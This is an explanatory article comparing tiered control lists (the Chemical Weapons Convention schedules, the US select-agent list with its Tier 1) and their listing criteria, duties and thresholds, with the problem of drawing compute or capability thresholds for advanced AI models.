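# Tiered control lists for hazards that rise by degrees: chemical schedules, select agents and AI models

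## What is a tiered control list, and why is a gradual hazard hard to sort?

A tiered control list is an official list of dangerous items divided into levels, with stricter legal duties at higher levels. Governments keep such lists for chemicals that could be used as weapons, for pathogens and toxins, and for drugs. Lawmakers have recently begun to set special rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they face much the same problem in sorting them.

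The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three tiers, called schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty, and OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists sulfur mustard, or mustard gas, in Schedule 1, the strictest. Phosgene, a gas that damages the lungs, is in Schedule 3, the mildest. Yet the two are about equally poisonous to breathe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report *Sulfur Mustard Results* gives 2.1 milligrams per cubic metre of air as the level above which an hour's exposure may kill, and the EPA figure for phosgene is about 3. The levels are also close for four and eight hours of exposure, but for ten minutes the phosgene level is nearly four times that of sulfur mustard.

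Peaceful use separates the chemicals. Sulfur mustard has almost none. Americans use it only for research, according to *Sulfur Mustard (formerly called Mustard Gas)* (2013), a fact sheet from ATSDR, the US toxic substances agency. Doctors once treated psoriasis with it, but *Facts About Sulfur Mustard*, an archived US government page, lists no medical use today. Phosgene, by contrast, is a major industrial chemical used to make plastics and pesticides, according to *Phosgene*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

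The duties differ by tier. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne of them in total. A British factory has to declare its phosgene production only if it makes more than 30 tonnes in a year, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance. The tiers therefore don't rank chemicals by how deadly they are. Mustard gas is in Schedule 1, although CDC's *Mustard Gas* reports that in the First World War it killed fewer than 5% of the exposed people who got medical care.

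### Lists, tiers, criteria and thresholds

A control list is an official list of items whose possession, making, transfer or use carries legal duties. A tier is a level within that list. A listing criterion is a stated property, such as toxicity or lack of peaceful use, that counts for or against listing an item or placing it in a given tier. A threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which an item enters a list or moves to another tier.

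Officials must use judgement to apply a criterion such as "little or no use", whereas a threshold needs something they can count. Thresholds also set when a duty begins within a tier. The 30 tonnes above is one such threshold. Another is 200 tonnes, at which a Schedule 3 site becomes open to international inspection, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Crossing either threshold does not change the chemical's schedule.

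Every tiered list involves deciding whether an item belongs on the list and how strictly to control it. For years, US regulators made only the first decision for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health. *Trimming tiers*, a review of the select-agent list, traces it to 1996, when it had 46 entries. By 2008 it had grown to 79. As late as 2010, a committee of the US National Research Council noted in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) that the list was not graded by risk, although some of its agents require level 4, the highest laboratory containment, and others are handled at level 2. An executive order that year directed officials to improve the programme. They cut the list to 66 agents and designated the most dangerous as Tier 1.

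A list without tiers applies the same duties to every item. If regulators write those duties for the most dangerous item, they burden work on all the others, but duties written for the typical item are too weak for the most dangerous one. Regulators can also shorten the list, which leaves moderately dangerous items uncontrolled. Tiers let them match duties more closely to each item's hazard, but they must then justify the boundaries between tiers as well as the boundary of the list itself.

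### Why regulators use lists

An alternative to a list is a general duty, such as a ban on holding "unreasonably dangerous" materials. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set only afterwards, when a court or an official applies them to what somebody did. A list of named items is a rule, because anyone can look up an item beforehand and learn which duties apply.

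That kind of notice matters most where the penalties are heavy. People who work with select agents need clearance through an FBI background check, and breaking the regulations can bring up to ten years in prison, so a laboratory has to know whether the regulations cover the cultures it keeps. The National Research Council committee saw a need for greater clarity among researchers, hobbyists, companies that make DNA to order and the police. An unclear boundary harms both companies and the public, for reasons that aren't specific to AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how AI laws should describe the systems they cover, explains that some companies do more than the law requires out of caution and others do less by mistake and are punished, while the public suffers from weaker compliance, costlier enforcement and more lawsuits over scope.

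Lists are also easy to enforce once they exist. Experts make the difficult judgement about a hazard when they draw up the list, and an inspector then only has to match names against an inventory. For select agents, this produces what the National Research Council committee called a "chain of custody", in which a named agent passes from one registered holder to another and keeps the legal status attached to its name. In *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists*, Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) criticise lists of species for many purposes but consider them an excellent tool for controlling access to whole organisms and for cases where possession itself is a crime.

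### What lists give up

The first drawback of a list of names is that it covers only what its drafters knew about. Scientists must name and study a new pathogen before officials can consider listing it. In 2010, the National Research Council committee accepted this delay as appropriate for the select-agent rules, whose purpose is to keep known dangerous agents out of the wrong hands. It reasoned that experience with an agent was the only reliable guide to its hazard, since nobody could predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Millett and colleagues think the science has advanced since then, and they want databases of worrying sequences and functions to be used alongside the lists.

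Some indirect evidence suggests that the gap is wide. The US policy on dual-use research, which is research that could be used for harm as well as good, applies only to certain experiments on a fixed list of pathogens. In a 2009 survey that Millett and colleagues cite, more than two-thirds of the life scientists who said their own work had dual-use potential were doing work that would have fallen outside the policy. Because the scientists were judging their own work, the figure measures the mismatch between the list and what researchers worry about, not the number of dangers the list misses.

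A list may also draw attention away from whatever is not on it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* compares relying on a list to searching under a lamppost, because regulators tighten the rules on listed agents, perhaps slowing useful research, while neglecting other threats. Its example is the Zika virus, which experts did little to anticipate. The argument is plausible, but one case cannot establish that the list caused the neglect, since experts might have overlooked Zika without a list.

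The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the coverage problem through a catch-all rule, which covers unlisted items by their purpose or effect. Its schedules identify chemicals for declaration and inspection but, according to the OPCW text, do not define chemical weapons. A poison that appears in no schedule can still be an illegal weapon if someone intends to use it as one. The rule restores coverage but makes classification less certain, because purpose is harder to check than a name.

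Lists can also err by including things that need little control. The Australia Group, an association of exporting countries, has agreed on export controls that cover "SARS-related coronaviruses". Millett and colleagues point out that this wording may have covered the virus that causes COVID-19 when it was already circulating widely and researchers urgently needed access to it. A narrower entry avoids this error but is more likely to miss organisms as harmful as those listed.

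A list also loses fine gradations of hazard, because it sorts each item into a yes or a no, or at best into a handful of levels. The National Research Council committee wrote that "biology is not binary." One microorganism may be highly virulent but spread poorly between people, while another may spread easily but cause only mild illness. Each property varies by degrees, and the committee concluded that no single criterion or absolute threshold could identify biological threats.

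### Where the duty jumps and the hazard does not

In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, the legal scholar Adam Kolber (2021) calls a law smooth if a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the legal result, and bumpy if a gradual change sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. Criminal law has many bumps. Recklessness comes in every degree, but recklessness that causes a death can count as manslaughter or, if it is extreme enough, as murder, and the sentences may differ by decades. Eisenberg describes the same pattern in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, where a minuscule difference in harm or culpability can drastically alter the outcome. *brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the more familiar example of an airline that charges double for a bag one gram over the limit.

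In a tiered control list, duties jump from one tier to the next even when the hazard rises gradually. Suppose officials could score both an item's hazard and the burden of its duties from 0 to 100. Under a smooth law, the burden would equal the hazard score, and an official who misjudged an item by two points would set its burden wrong by two points. Now suppose the law draws a single line at 50, with a burden of 10 below it and 90 above. Items that score 49 and 51 are nearly identical, but the second carries nine times the burden of the first, so the same two-point misjudgement can set the burden wrong by 80 points. Items that score 51 and 99 carry identical duties, although their hazards differ greatly.

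Adding tiers makes individual sorting errors smaller but doesn't reduce the total possible error. Suppose 1,000 items are spread evenly along the scale, with scores that may be off by one point in either direction. With one line, about 20 items are close enough that they could end up on the wrong side, each with an error of 80. If the jump is split into four steps of 20, about 80 items are close to a line, each with a possible error of 20, so the total is still 1,600. The worst single error is a quarter as large, and items at 51 and 99 no longer carry the same duties, but there are four times as many borderline cases to argue over.

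Regulators can sometimes make duties rise smoothly with the hazard. For example, fees and the frequency of inspections can rise with quantity. But many of the most important duties, such as registering a laboratory or checking a worker's background, are hard to divide into degrees. A sliding scale also needs a single measured quantity, such as income for income tax. A pathogen's hazard depends on virulence, transmissibility, the availability of treatments and several other properties, so somebody has to decide how to combine them before there is a scale.

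Kolber also asks how anyone can place a line well. He imagines a hundred women lined up by height and a person who must say where "tall" begins, without knowing whether the purpose is to reach a high shelf or to play professional basketball. No answer is better than another until the purpose is clear. Kolber thinks much legal line drawing is done without this knowledge, and he proposes using the consequences of a category to give its cut-off meaning. For a control list, this implies that nobody can sensibly decide whether an agent is "dangerous enough" for the top tier without knowing what that tier requires. Officials who set the criteria first and the duties years later face the same problem. A cut-off can also change behaviour, since people may adjust what they make to stay just below it.

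### The same difficulty in AI

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data instead of from a programmer's instructions. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A capability evaluation tests what the finished model can do, often with a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks or questions. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the other means that person has. A model that only repeats a library book gives almost none. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse or theft, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening what users ask, or guarding the weights. A model has open weights if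 its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Safeguards that depend on the developer's computers then no longer protect the model.

AI ability tends to grow gradually with training compute. A law that sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a figure that a US executive order used in 2023, treats a model trained with slightly more than that amount differently from one trained with slightly less, though a user might be unable to tell them apart. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk, so even a precise threshold can sort models by something two steps removed from the hazard.

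AI models differ from chemicals and pathogens in three ways that could weaken the comparison, though all three are differences of degree. A model has many uses, so a control aimed at one dangerous ability also burdens much ordinary work. It can be copied easily, and a government cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Its ability can be measured only imperfectly, and mostly after training, whereas a chemist can identify and weigh a compound. But phosgene also has many uses, pathogens multiply, and the hazard of a new virus is hard to measure before anyone has experience with it.

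## How do the chemical weapons schedules decide what goes where?

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains guidelines for each of its three schedules, which the OPCW publishes with the lists. Member states use these guidelines when considering which schedule, if any, a chemical belongs in. The guidelines cover a chemical's history as a weapon, its toxicity, its role in making other listed chemicals and its peaceful uses.

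States consider three criteria when deciding whether a chemical belongs in Schedule 1. The first is whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. The second is whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the treaty's aims, for at least one of three reasons: its structure closely resembles that of a Schedule 1 chemical, so chemists would expect similar properties; its toxicity and other properties would let it work as a weapon; or it may be a precursor (a chemical that reacts to form another) in the last stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical. The third is whether it has little or no use for purposes the treaty allows.

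The guidelines for Schedules 2 and 3 follow the same pattern in weaker words.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the treaty's aims | "high risk" | "significant risk" | "risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "would" enable use as a weapon | "could" enable it | "might" enable it |
| History as a weapon | Counts towards listing | Not a criterion | Counts towards listing |
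| Role as a precursor | Last stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical | Final-stage reactions, or importance in production | Importance in production |
| Peaceful use | "little or no use" | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

Nobody can measure the difference between "would", "could" and "might". The guidelines give no toxicity threshold for Schedule 1 and no figure for a "large" commercial quantity. States must take the criteria "into account", but the guidelines don't specify how to weigh them, how many a chemical has to meet, or what happens when they conflict. The drafters could write a more definite rule when they wanted one, since any one of the three grounds is enough to show a high risk, but they left the overall decision open to argument. Two governments could therefore apply the guidelines in good faith to the same chemical and choose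 different schedules.

The wording on peaceful use also leaves it unclear where to list a chemical that laboratories need in small amounts. The laboratory use counts against Schedule 1, which is meant for chemicals with "little or no use", and the lack of large-scale commercial production fits Schedule 2. The choice depends largely on how much use counts as "little".

Official summaries for industry are simpler than the guidelines. UK government guidance (2016) describes the schedules as "roughly based on the degree of commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare". The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for companies, likewise explains the grouping by commercial use and potential risk, and neither description mentions toxicity.

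### Four placements

Each schedule lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B. *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), OPCW's annotated edition of the lists, shows which schedule and part particular chemicals are in.

Sarin, a nerve agent, is in part A of Schedule 1. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and it has almost no civilian use, so it clearly meets every relevant criterion for the top tier. Its entry defines a family of chemicals and names sarin only as an example. Every chemical that fits the definition is in Schedule 1, whether or not the list names it.

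Ricin, a poison found in castor beans, is also in part A of Schedule 1, but the reasons are less clear. According to *Peaceful application of Ricin* (Bhushan, 2018), states listed it because it was toxic, was easily available and had no known peaceful use at the time. Availability is not among the guidelines' criteria, although it might count as one of the "other properties". Ricin does meet the criterion on history, because the United States and its allies developed it as a weapon during the Second World War, and the criterion covers development even without use.

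Toxicity alone can't explain why ricin is in the schedules. According to an OPCW fact sheet, one of the botulinum toxins is thought to be the most toxic substance in the world, yet the schedules include no botulinum toxin. Ricin and saxitoxin, a poison from aquatic microorganisms, are the only biological toxins listed. Bhushan describes them as placeholders, ricin for protein toxins and saxitoxin for non-protein toxins.

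Ricin is listed in Schedule 1, which created a problem for the castor oil industry because the beans it processes contain ricin. If castor oil plants counted as ricin producers, they would face the strictest duties in the treaty. States referred the question to their scientific advisers in 1997 and decided, in OPCW's *Reporting of Ricin Production* (2000), that the plants need not report under Schedule 1.

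Saxitoxin needed an exception as well. Both governments involved in a transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical must normally give 30 days' notice, which prevented quick shipments of diagnostic kits containing a little of the toxin. According to Bhushan, Canada proposed a change in 1998 that took effect the following year. Governments can now give notice at the time of transfer for medical or diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less. In both cases states eased a requirement but left the chemical in its tier. States first changed the schedules themselves in 2019, when they added chemicals to Schedule 1, according to a chapter on the treaty by Johan Rautenbach and Vanya Kumar of the OPCW in a World Trade Organization volume.

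Thiodiglycol is listed in part B of Schedule 2 as a precursor, for what a weapon maker could turn it into rather than for its own toxicity. Rautenbach and Kumar note that it also has a civilian use in dyeing textiles, and contrast it with triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 precursor used in cosmetics and cement. Importance in making listed chemicals is a criterion for both schedules, so the choice between them has to depend on the degree of risk and the scale of commercial production.

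A chemical's history as a weapon and its lethality do not by themselves decide its schedule. If they did, phosgene would be in Schedule 1, but it is the first entry in part A of Schedule 3. *Mechanism of Phosgene-Induced Acute Lung Injury and Treatment Strategy*, a medical review, reports that Germany first used phosgene as a weapon on 19 December 1915, injuring more than 1,000 British soldiers and killing more than 100. The review also reports that phosgene made up 25% of the chemical agents produced in the First World War but caused 85% of the deaths from them.

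### Legitimate use outranks lethality

Phosgene is in the mildest tier because industry needs it. Factories make about 12 million tonnes a year, and *Phosgene-Induced acute lung injury*, another medical review, cites a forecast of 18.6 million tonnes by 2030. If phosgene were in Schedule 1, which limits each member state to one tonne, the treaty's 193 members could hold at most 193 tonnes in total, less than 1/60,000 of a year's production.

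Other poisons of the First World War fit the same pattern. Hydrogen cyanide and chloropicrin, which also have commercial uses, are in Schedule 3 with phosgene. Chlorine, which German forces released at Ypres in 1915, is in no schedule. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a historical review, finds that phosgene killed a larger share of its victims than chlorine did. Lethality may therefore partly explain why only phosgene is scheduled, though neither chemical is near the top tier.

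In practice, a chemical that industry needs in bulk is almost certain to stay out of Schedule 1, however many people it has killed. The guidelines contain no such rule. Lethality matters more among chemicals that industry can do without, but even these are not ranked strictly by lethality, as botulinum toxin shows.

This order of priorities protects industry, but it also suits inspectors. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to keep a tonne of sarin, so finding one is strong evidence of a weapons programme. A tonne of phosgene at a plastics factory is very weak evidence of one, so to learn whether anyone is misusing it, an inspector has to know how much the factory made, how much it used and where the rest went. The schedules therefore sort chemicals partly by how much suspicion their presence should arouse, which is different from how much harm they could do.

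### What each schedule requires

The treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, contains the duties for each tier. The main ones are these:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective | Any purpose the treaty allows | Any purpose the treaty allows |
| National limit | 1 tonne in total | None | None |
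| Site declaration | All production, except laboratories making under 100 g a year for non-protective purposes | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 30 tonnes a year |
| Routine inspection | Every declared facility | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year, with sites picked at random |
| International transfers | Member states only, with notice and no passing on to a third state | Member states only | Non-members too, with an end-use certificate |

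A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must normally do so at a single small-scale facility, where inspectors install monitoring instruments. It may approve other facilities, but none may make more than 10 kilograms a year. "Protective" purposes are those connected with defence against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks. The treaty allows other chemicals to be used for industrial and agricultural purposes, but not those in Schedule 1.

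The annex's rules for Schedules 2 and 3 mostly require tracking and don't restrict production. Plants must declare Schedule 2 chemicals that they make, process or consume, but Schedule 3 chemicals only if they make them. A company that buys and uses up phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, therefore doesn't have to declare its site under this rule, however much it buys. Before a Schedule 3 chemical goes to a non-member state, the exporter's government must obtain an end-use certificate, in which the receiving state names the users and their purposes and promises that the chemical won't be used for weapons or re-exported.

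Inspections also become lighter from Schedule 2 to Schedule 3. The Verification Annex allows an inspection of a Schedule 2 site to last up to 96 hours and requires 48 hours' notice. At a Schedule 3 site, the limit is 24 hours and the state gets 120 hours' notice. At both, inspectors check that the declarations are accurate and that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present. Verifying that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to a forbidden purpose is a stated aim only at Schedule 2 sites.

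The Convention limits the combined number of yearly inspections of a state's Schedule 3 sites and plants that make unlisted chemicals to three plus 5% of the declared total, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 of these sites would thus receive at most eight inspections a year. The limit applies only to routine inspections, and another member state can still ask for a challenge inspection if it suspects a violation.

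### A second grading by quantity

Quantity thresholds create finer grades within each tier. Schedule 2 has three sets of thresholds for declaration and inspection. The lowest set applies only to the incapacitating agent BZ, which a plant must declare above 1 kilogram, and the plant is subject to inspection above 10 kilograms. The thresholds are 100 kilograms and 1 tonne for the other toxic chemicals in part A, and 1 tonne and 10 tonnes for precursors such as thiodiglycol. Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, has a declaration threshold of 30 tonnes, which is 30,000 times that for BZ.

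Quantity thresholds can reduce the need for extra schedules. States could agree that BZ was more worrying than other Schedule 2 chemicals and give it a lower threshold, without moving it to Schedule 1, where the one-tonne limit and the narrow list of purposes would apply. But each threshold also adds a point at which duties suddenly increase.

Within Schedule 2, the annex makes these jumps less abrupt by allowing the intensity of inspection to vary. On their first visit, inspectors assess the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts in storage, the plant's capacity and how easily its owners could convert it to weapons production. The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often and how closely to inspect the plant afterwards. The degree of toxicity therefore affects inspections, even though the listing guidelines set no scale for it.

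Some duties also apply to chemicals outside the schedules. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the owner of a plant site must declare it if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site handbook explains that the concern is the equipment, which might also be used to make weapons. These plants are in effect a fourth tier, based on what a factory could make rather than on any particular chemical in it.

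### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Convention defines chemical weapons as all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This catch-all rule, called the general purpose criterion, applies whether or not a chemical is on a schedule. The definition also includes munitions and equipment designed to release such chemicals.

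The definition of a toxic chemical is equally broad, covering any chemical, whatever its origin, that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on poisoning people.

*Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* (Forman and Kelle, 2022) describes the rule as a complete ban on toxic chemicals unless they have a legitimate use and the state can show that its amounts fit that use. The condition on types and quantities matters because intentions are hard to prove. If a government says it keeps phosgene for making plastics, inspectors can compare the amount with what its plastics factories could use. A large surplus would undermine the explanation even if nobody found a written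 plan for an attack.

Under this definition, a chemical's schedule does not affect whether a weapon made from it is illegal. A shell filled with phosgene is as much a chemical weapon as one filled with sarin, while a few grams of sarin in a laboratory that tests protective equipment are not a chemical weapon. During the OPCW investigation of an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, people repeatedly asked whether chlorine was a chemical weapon. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, but it is a chemical weapon whenever somebody releases it to harm or kill.

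The schedules help officials notice a suspicious purpose, but only for selected chemicals above certain amounts. Chlorine is not on the schedules, and the rules for unlisted organic chemicals don't cover it either, because it contains no carbon. Its misuse is illegal, but the treaty's routine declarations are little help in detecting it.

### Disputes over the placements

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows industry to possess phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, but its general purpose criterion forbids anyone to hold either chemical for use as a weapon. A ban on all possession would have closed the industries that depend on them. Some critics think the treaty too lenient towards such industrial poisons. *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the National Center for Public Policy Research in 1997 shortly before the US Senate voted on the treaty, called it impractical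 because it did not prohibit possession of the two chemicals, which were too widely used in commerce to ban. As a legal objection, this overlooks the general purpose criterion.

Industry's needs explain why phosgene is not in Schedule 1, but they don't fully explain why it is not in Schedule 2, which has no limit on production. Moving it to Schedule 2 would bring longer inspections, a specific check for diversion and a ban on sales to the few countries outside the treaty. It would also put many more plants under inspection and take up inspectors' time at sites where misuse is unlikely. The guidelines reflect a judgement that the added inspection burden was too great for chemicals made in bulk. That judgement is defensible, but it doesn't show that phosgene is less dangerous.

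Bhushan makes the opposite objection, that ricin no longer belongs under rules written for chemicals without peaceful uses. She points to cancer research, laboratory reagents and possible products for removing human hair and treating hides. She also argues that ricin has a poor record as a weapon, with no confirmed death from its use as one. Her paper argues for commercial use, and its evidence for a change since the treaty is weaker than it first appears, because the early clinical trial she presents among new findings dates from 1984, nine years before the treaty opened for signature.

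Schedule 1 permits research, medical and pharmaceutical work, so the listing does not forbid a ricin-based cancer drug. It does rule out cosmetics and leather treatment, which are not permitted purposes. Bhushan has a stronger point about incentives. If a chemical is in Schedule 1 because it has little use, and companies avoid developing uses because it is in Schedule 1, its lack of use may partly result from the listing. She compares ricin with botulinum toxin, which stayed off the schedules and became a successful medicine. This doesn't prove that listing made the difference, because US regulators approved botulinum toxin as a drug in 1989, before the treaty existed, and ricin might have failed commercially under any rules.

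The choice of ricin and saxitoxin also looks odd as a judgment of threat. In a report for OPCW (2023), a working group of scientists identified the nine toxins or toxin families most likely to matter in an investigation of alleged use. Seven of them, including the botulinum toxins, are not in Schedule 1. The scientists rated toxins on weighted criteria that included past use, availability, toxicity and stability. The schedule guidelines have no weights and do not mention availability or stability, so the different results are unsurprising. The working group was also choosing toxins that laboratories should be ready to identify, not ones that governments should restrict.

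The general purpose criterion already makes it illegal to use any of the nine as weapons, so the omissions don't weaken the ban, though they may leave a gap in preparedness. The working group expected the OPCW to keep concentrating on ricin and saxitoxin for the foreseeable future, and thought it impractical for the organisation to build its own capability for all nine. It recommended finding outside laboratories with the skills for the rest.

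## What puts a pathogen or toxin in the top tier of the US select-agent list?

Botulinum toxin is in the top tier of the US select-agent list, although it is not in the chemical weapons schedules. Ricin and saxitoxin, which are both in Schedule 1, are on the US list but below the top tier. American officials consider how much harm a pathogen or toxin could do and, for the top tier, how likely somebody is to use it in an attack. Unlike the treaty's guidelines, the US criteria do not include whether it has a peaceful use.

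### From one list to two levels

The list's legal criteria come from the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, six years after the list began. Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the final rule from the most recent completed review, sets out what the US health secretary must consider when deciding whether to list an agent:

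- the agent's effect on human health
- how contagious it is and how it reaches people
- whether effective treatments and vaccines are available
- any other criterion the secretary thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people.

Congress did not weight these criteria, and the last one lets officials consider almost any other relevant factor. CDC, which runs the human-health part of the list, has used it to consider how easily someone could produce or genetically alter an agent, how hard the clean-up would be and how much an outbreak would strain the health system. The Department of Agriculture keeps a parallel list of threats to animals and plants. CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly regulate agents that threaten both people and animals.

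The 2002 criteria determine only whether an agent is on the list. The top tier, Tier 1, comes from Executive Order 13546 of 2010. In the rule that put the order into effect, CDC (2012) defines Tier 1 agents as those that present "the greatest risk of deliberate misuse" and the most potential for mass casualties, or for devastating harm to the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence.

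A panel of federal experts assessed every agent in two ways. Biologists judged how much damage it could do. Experts from the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Justice then judged the risk of deliberate misuse, including whether anyone had weaponized it and whether adversaries were known to be interested in it. Agents that scored highly on both met the standard for Tier 1.

The panel used twenty criteria, which CDC published after commenters asked to see them. They fall into five groups:

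| Subject | Criteria | What the panel considered |
|---|---|---|
| Access and production | 3 | How easily someone could obtain, produce or modify the agent |
| Spread and persistence | 4 | How easily it could spread, and how long it survives |
| Harm to victims | 6 | Dose, existing immunity, illness, and death rates with and without treatment |
| Detection and response | 3 | Whether authorities could detect a release, diagnose the disease and counter it |
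| Wider costs | 4 | Strain on health services, economic damage, clean-up and long-term effects |

The published criteria have no weights and no passing score. But an agent needed high marks on both halves of the analysis, so the panel was in effect applying a knock-out rule, under which failing any one criterion keeps an item out of a tier. A deadly disease that nobody was likely to use as a weapon would not qualify, and neither would an agent that old weapons programmes favoured but that could no longer do much damage.

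The first Tier 1 contained thirteen agents, including the Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, botulinum toxin, and two viruses that infect livestock. Some commenters argued that a Tier 1 logically required a Tier 2. CDC rejected the idea and left the remaining agents without a tier label, because it did not want to suggest that they had become less dangerous and because more levels would complicate the work of laboratories and regulators.

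### What Tier 1 status requires

Besides the background checks on staff, any laboratory that holds a select agent must register, appoint a responsible official, write security and biosafety plans, train its workers and keep a detailed inventory.

*Trimming tiers* describes further duties for laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents. The laboratory must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. Staff must report changes in themselves or their colleagues that might affect their fitness for the work, and the laboratory must hold a yearly briefing on recognising insider threats. The building needs at least three security barriers, one of them monitored. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can delay an intruder until they arrive.

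These duties affect about half of the organisations registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. Of the 230 organisations registered in 2024, 52%, or about 120, had registered for Tier 1 agents.

### Which criteria seem to decide

During the 2012 review, commenters asked why Tier 1 contained bacteria that antibiotics can treat and that seldom spread between people, but left out viruses with no known treatment. One of these bacteria was *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia, or rabbit fever. CDC replied that the bacterium has a low infectious dose, survives well in the environment and has a well-documented history as a weapon.

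A pathogen's history as a weapon also affected whether it stayed on the list at all. Before 2012 the list included two related bacteria, *Rickettsia rickettsii*, which causes Rocky Mountain spotted fever, and *Rickettsia prowazekii*, which causes epidemic typhus. Commenters argued that both should be removed because they are not contagious, respond to antibiotics, and are hard to grow. CDC accepted this argument for *R. rickettsii* and removed it, but kept *R. prowazekii*, partly because several countries had investigated it as a weapon. CDC also cited its possibly very low infectious dose and the lack of a licensed vaccine.

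Elizabeth Wells, Christopher Grisham and Michael Parker of Georgetown University looked for such patterns across the whole list in *Trimming tiers* (2025). They searched the literature on each of the 15 agents now in Tier 1 and the 48 others, then compared the two groups.

| | Tier 1 | Other select agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mortality without treatment | 48.4% | 24.0% |
| Known past interest as a weapon | 80.0% | 52.1% |
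| Spreads between hosts | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Vaccine developed | 73.3% | 37.5% |
| Treatment available | 73.3% | 12.5% |
| Treatment that cuts mortality by at least 5% | 57.1% | 6.4% |

The difference in mortality is the firmest evidence that a criterion works as expected. If the two groups did not differ, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap is wider among agents that infect people (48.2% against 16.0%). The comparison across the whole list is rougher because the study had to count lost crop yield as mortality for plant diseases, which are all outside Tier 1.

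The evidence on weapons history is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The study uses an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a weapons history in the two groups, and treats a ratio of 3 or more as a real distinction. The ratio is 3.68, but it depends on very few cases. Twelve of the 15 Tier 1 agents have a known weapons history, and with one fewer the ratio would have been about 2.5. Among agents that infect people, it is only 2.75. The search also relied on public sources, many of them personal accounts, and governments keep weapons programmes secret. More than half of the agents outside Tier 1 have a weapons history too, so a weapons history alone can't be enough to put an agent in the top tier.

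Spread between hosts does not distinguish Tier 1 agents from the others on the list, although contagiousness is one of the statutory criteria. That makes sense because Tier 1 is about deliberate attacks, and an attack can harm many people even if none of them infects anyone else. Contagiousness may still affect whether an agent is listed, but comparing listed agents can't show this.

Under the criteria, a good treatment should count against a high tier, but the figures for vaccines and treatments run in the opposite direction. *Trimming tiers* suggests that this is because governments spent more on countermeasures for the agents they feared most. The figures show that having a treatment has not been enough to keep an agent out of Tier 1, but because this explanation is plausible, they don't show that officials ignored treatments.

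Tier 1 has only 15 agents, too few for the study to separate the influence of one criterion from another. The 15 are also not fully independent cases, since the two smallpox viruses have separate entries, as do botulinum toxin and the bacteria that make it. The comparison leaves out infectious dose and survival in the environment, which CDC cited repeatedly in 2012. The typical Tier 1 agent kills a large share of untreated victims and has already attracted weapon makers, but the properties missing from the study may have mattered just as much in placing agents in Tier 1.

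### The rule of December 2024

The next major review against these criteria took almost five years, although the law requires a review at least every two. CDC asked for comments in March 2020, proposed changes in January 2024 and published its final rule that December, when the Department of Agriculture published a matching one. Together, the two rules removed five agents, none of them in Tier 1. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), these were three species of *Brucella*, African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen.

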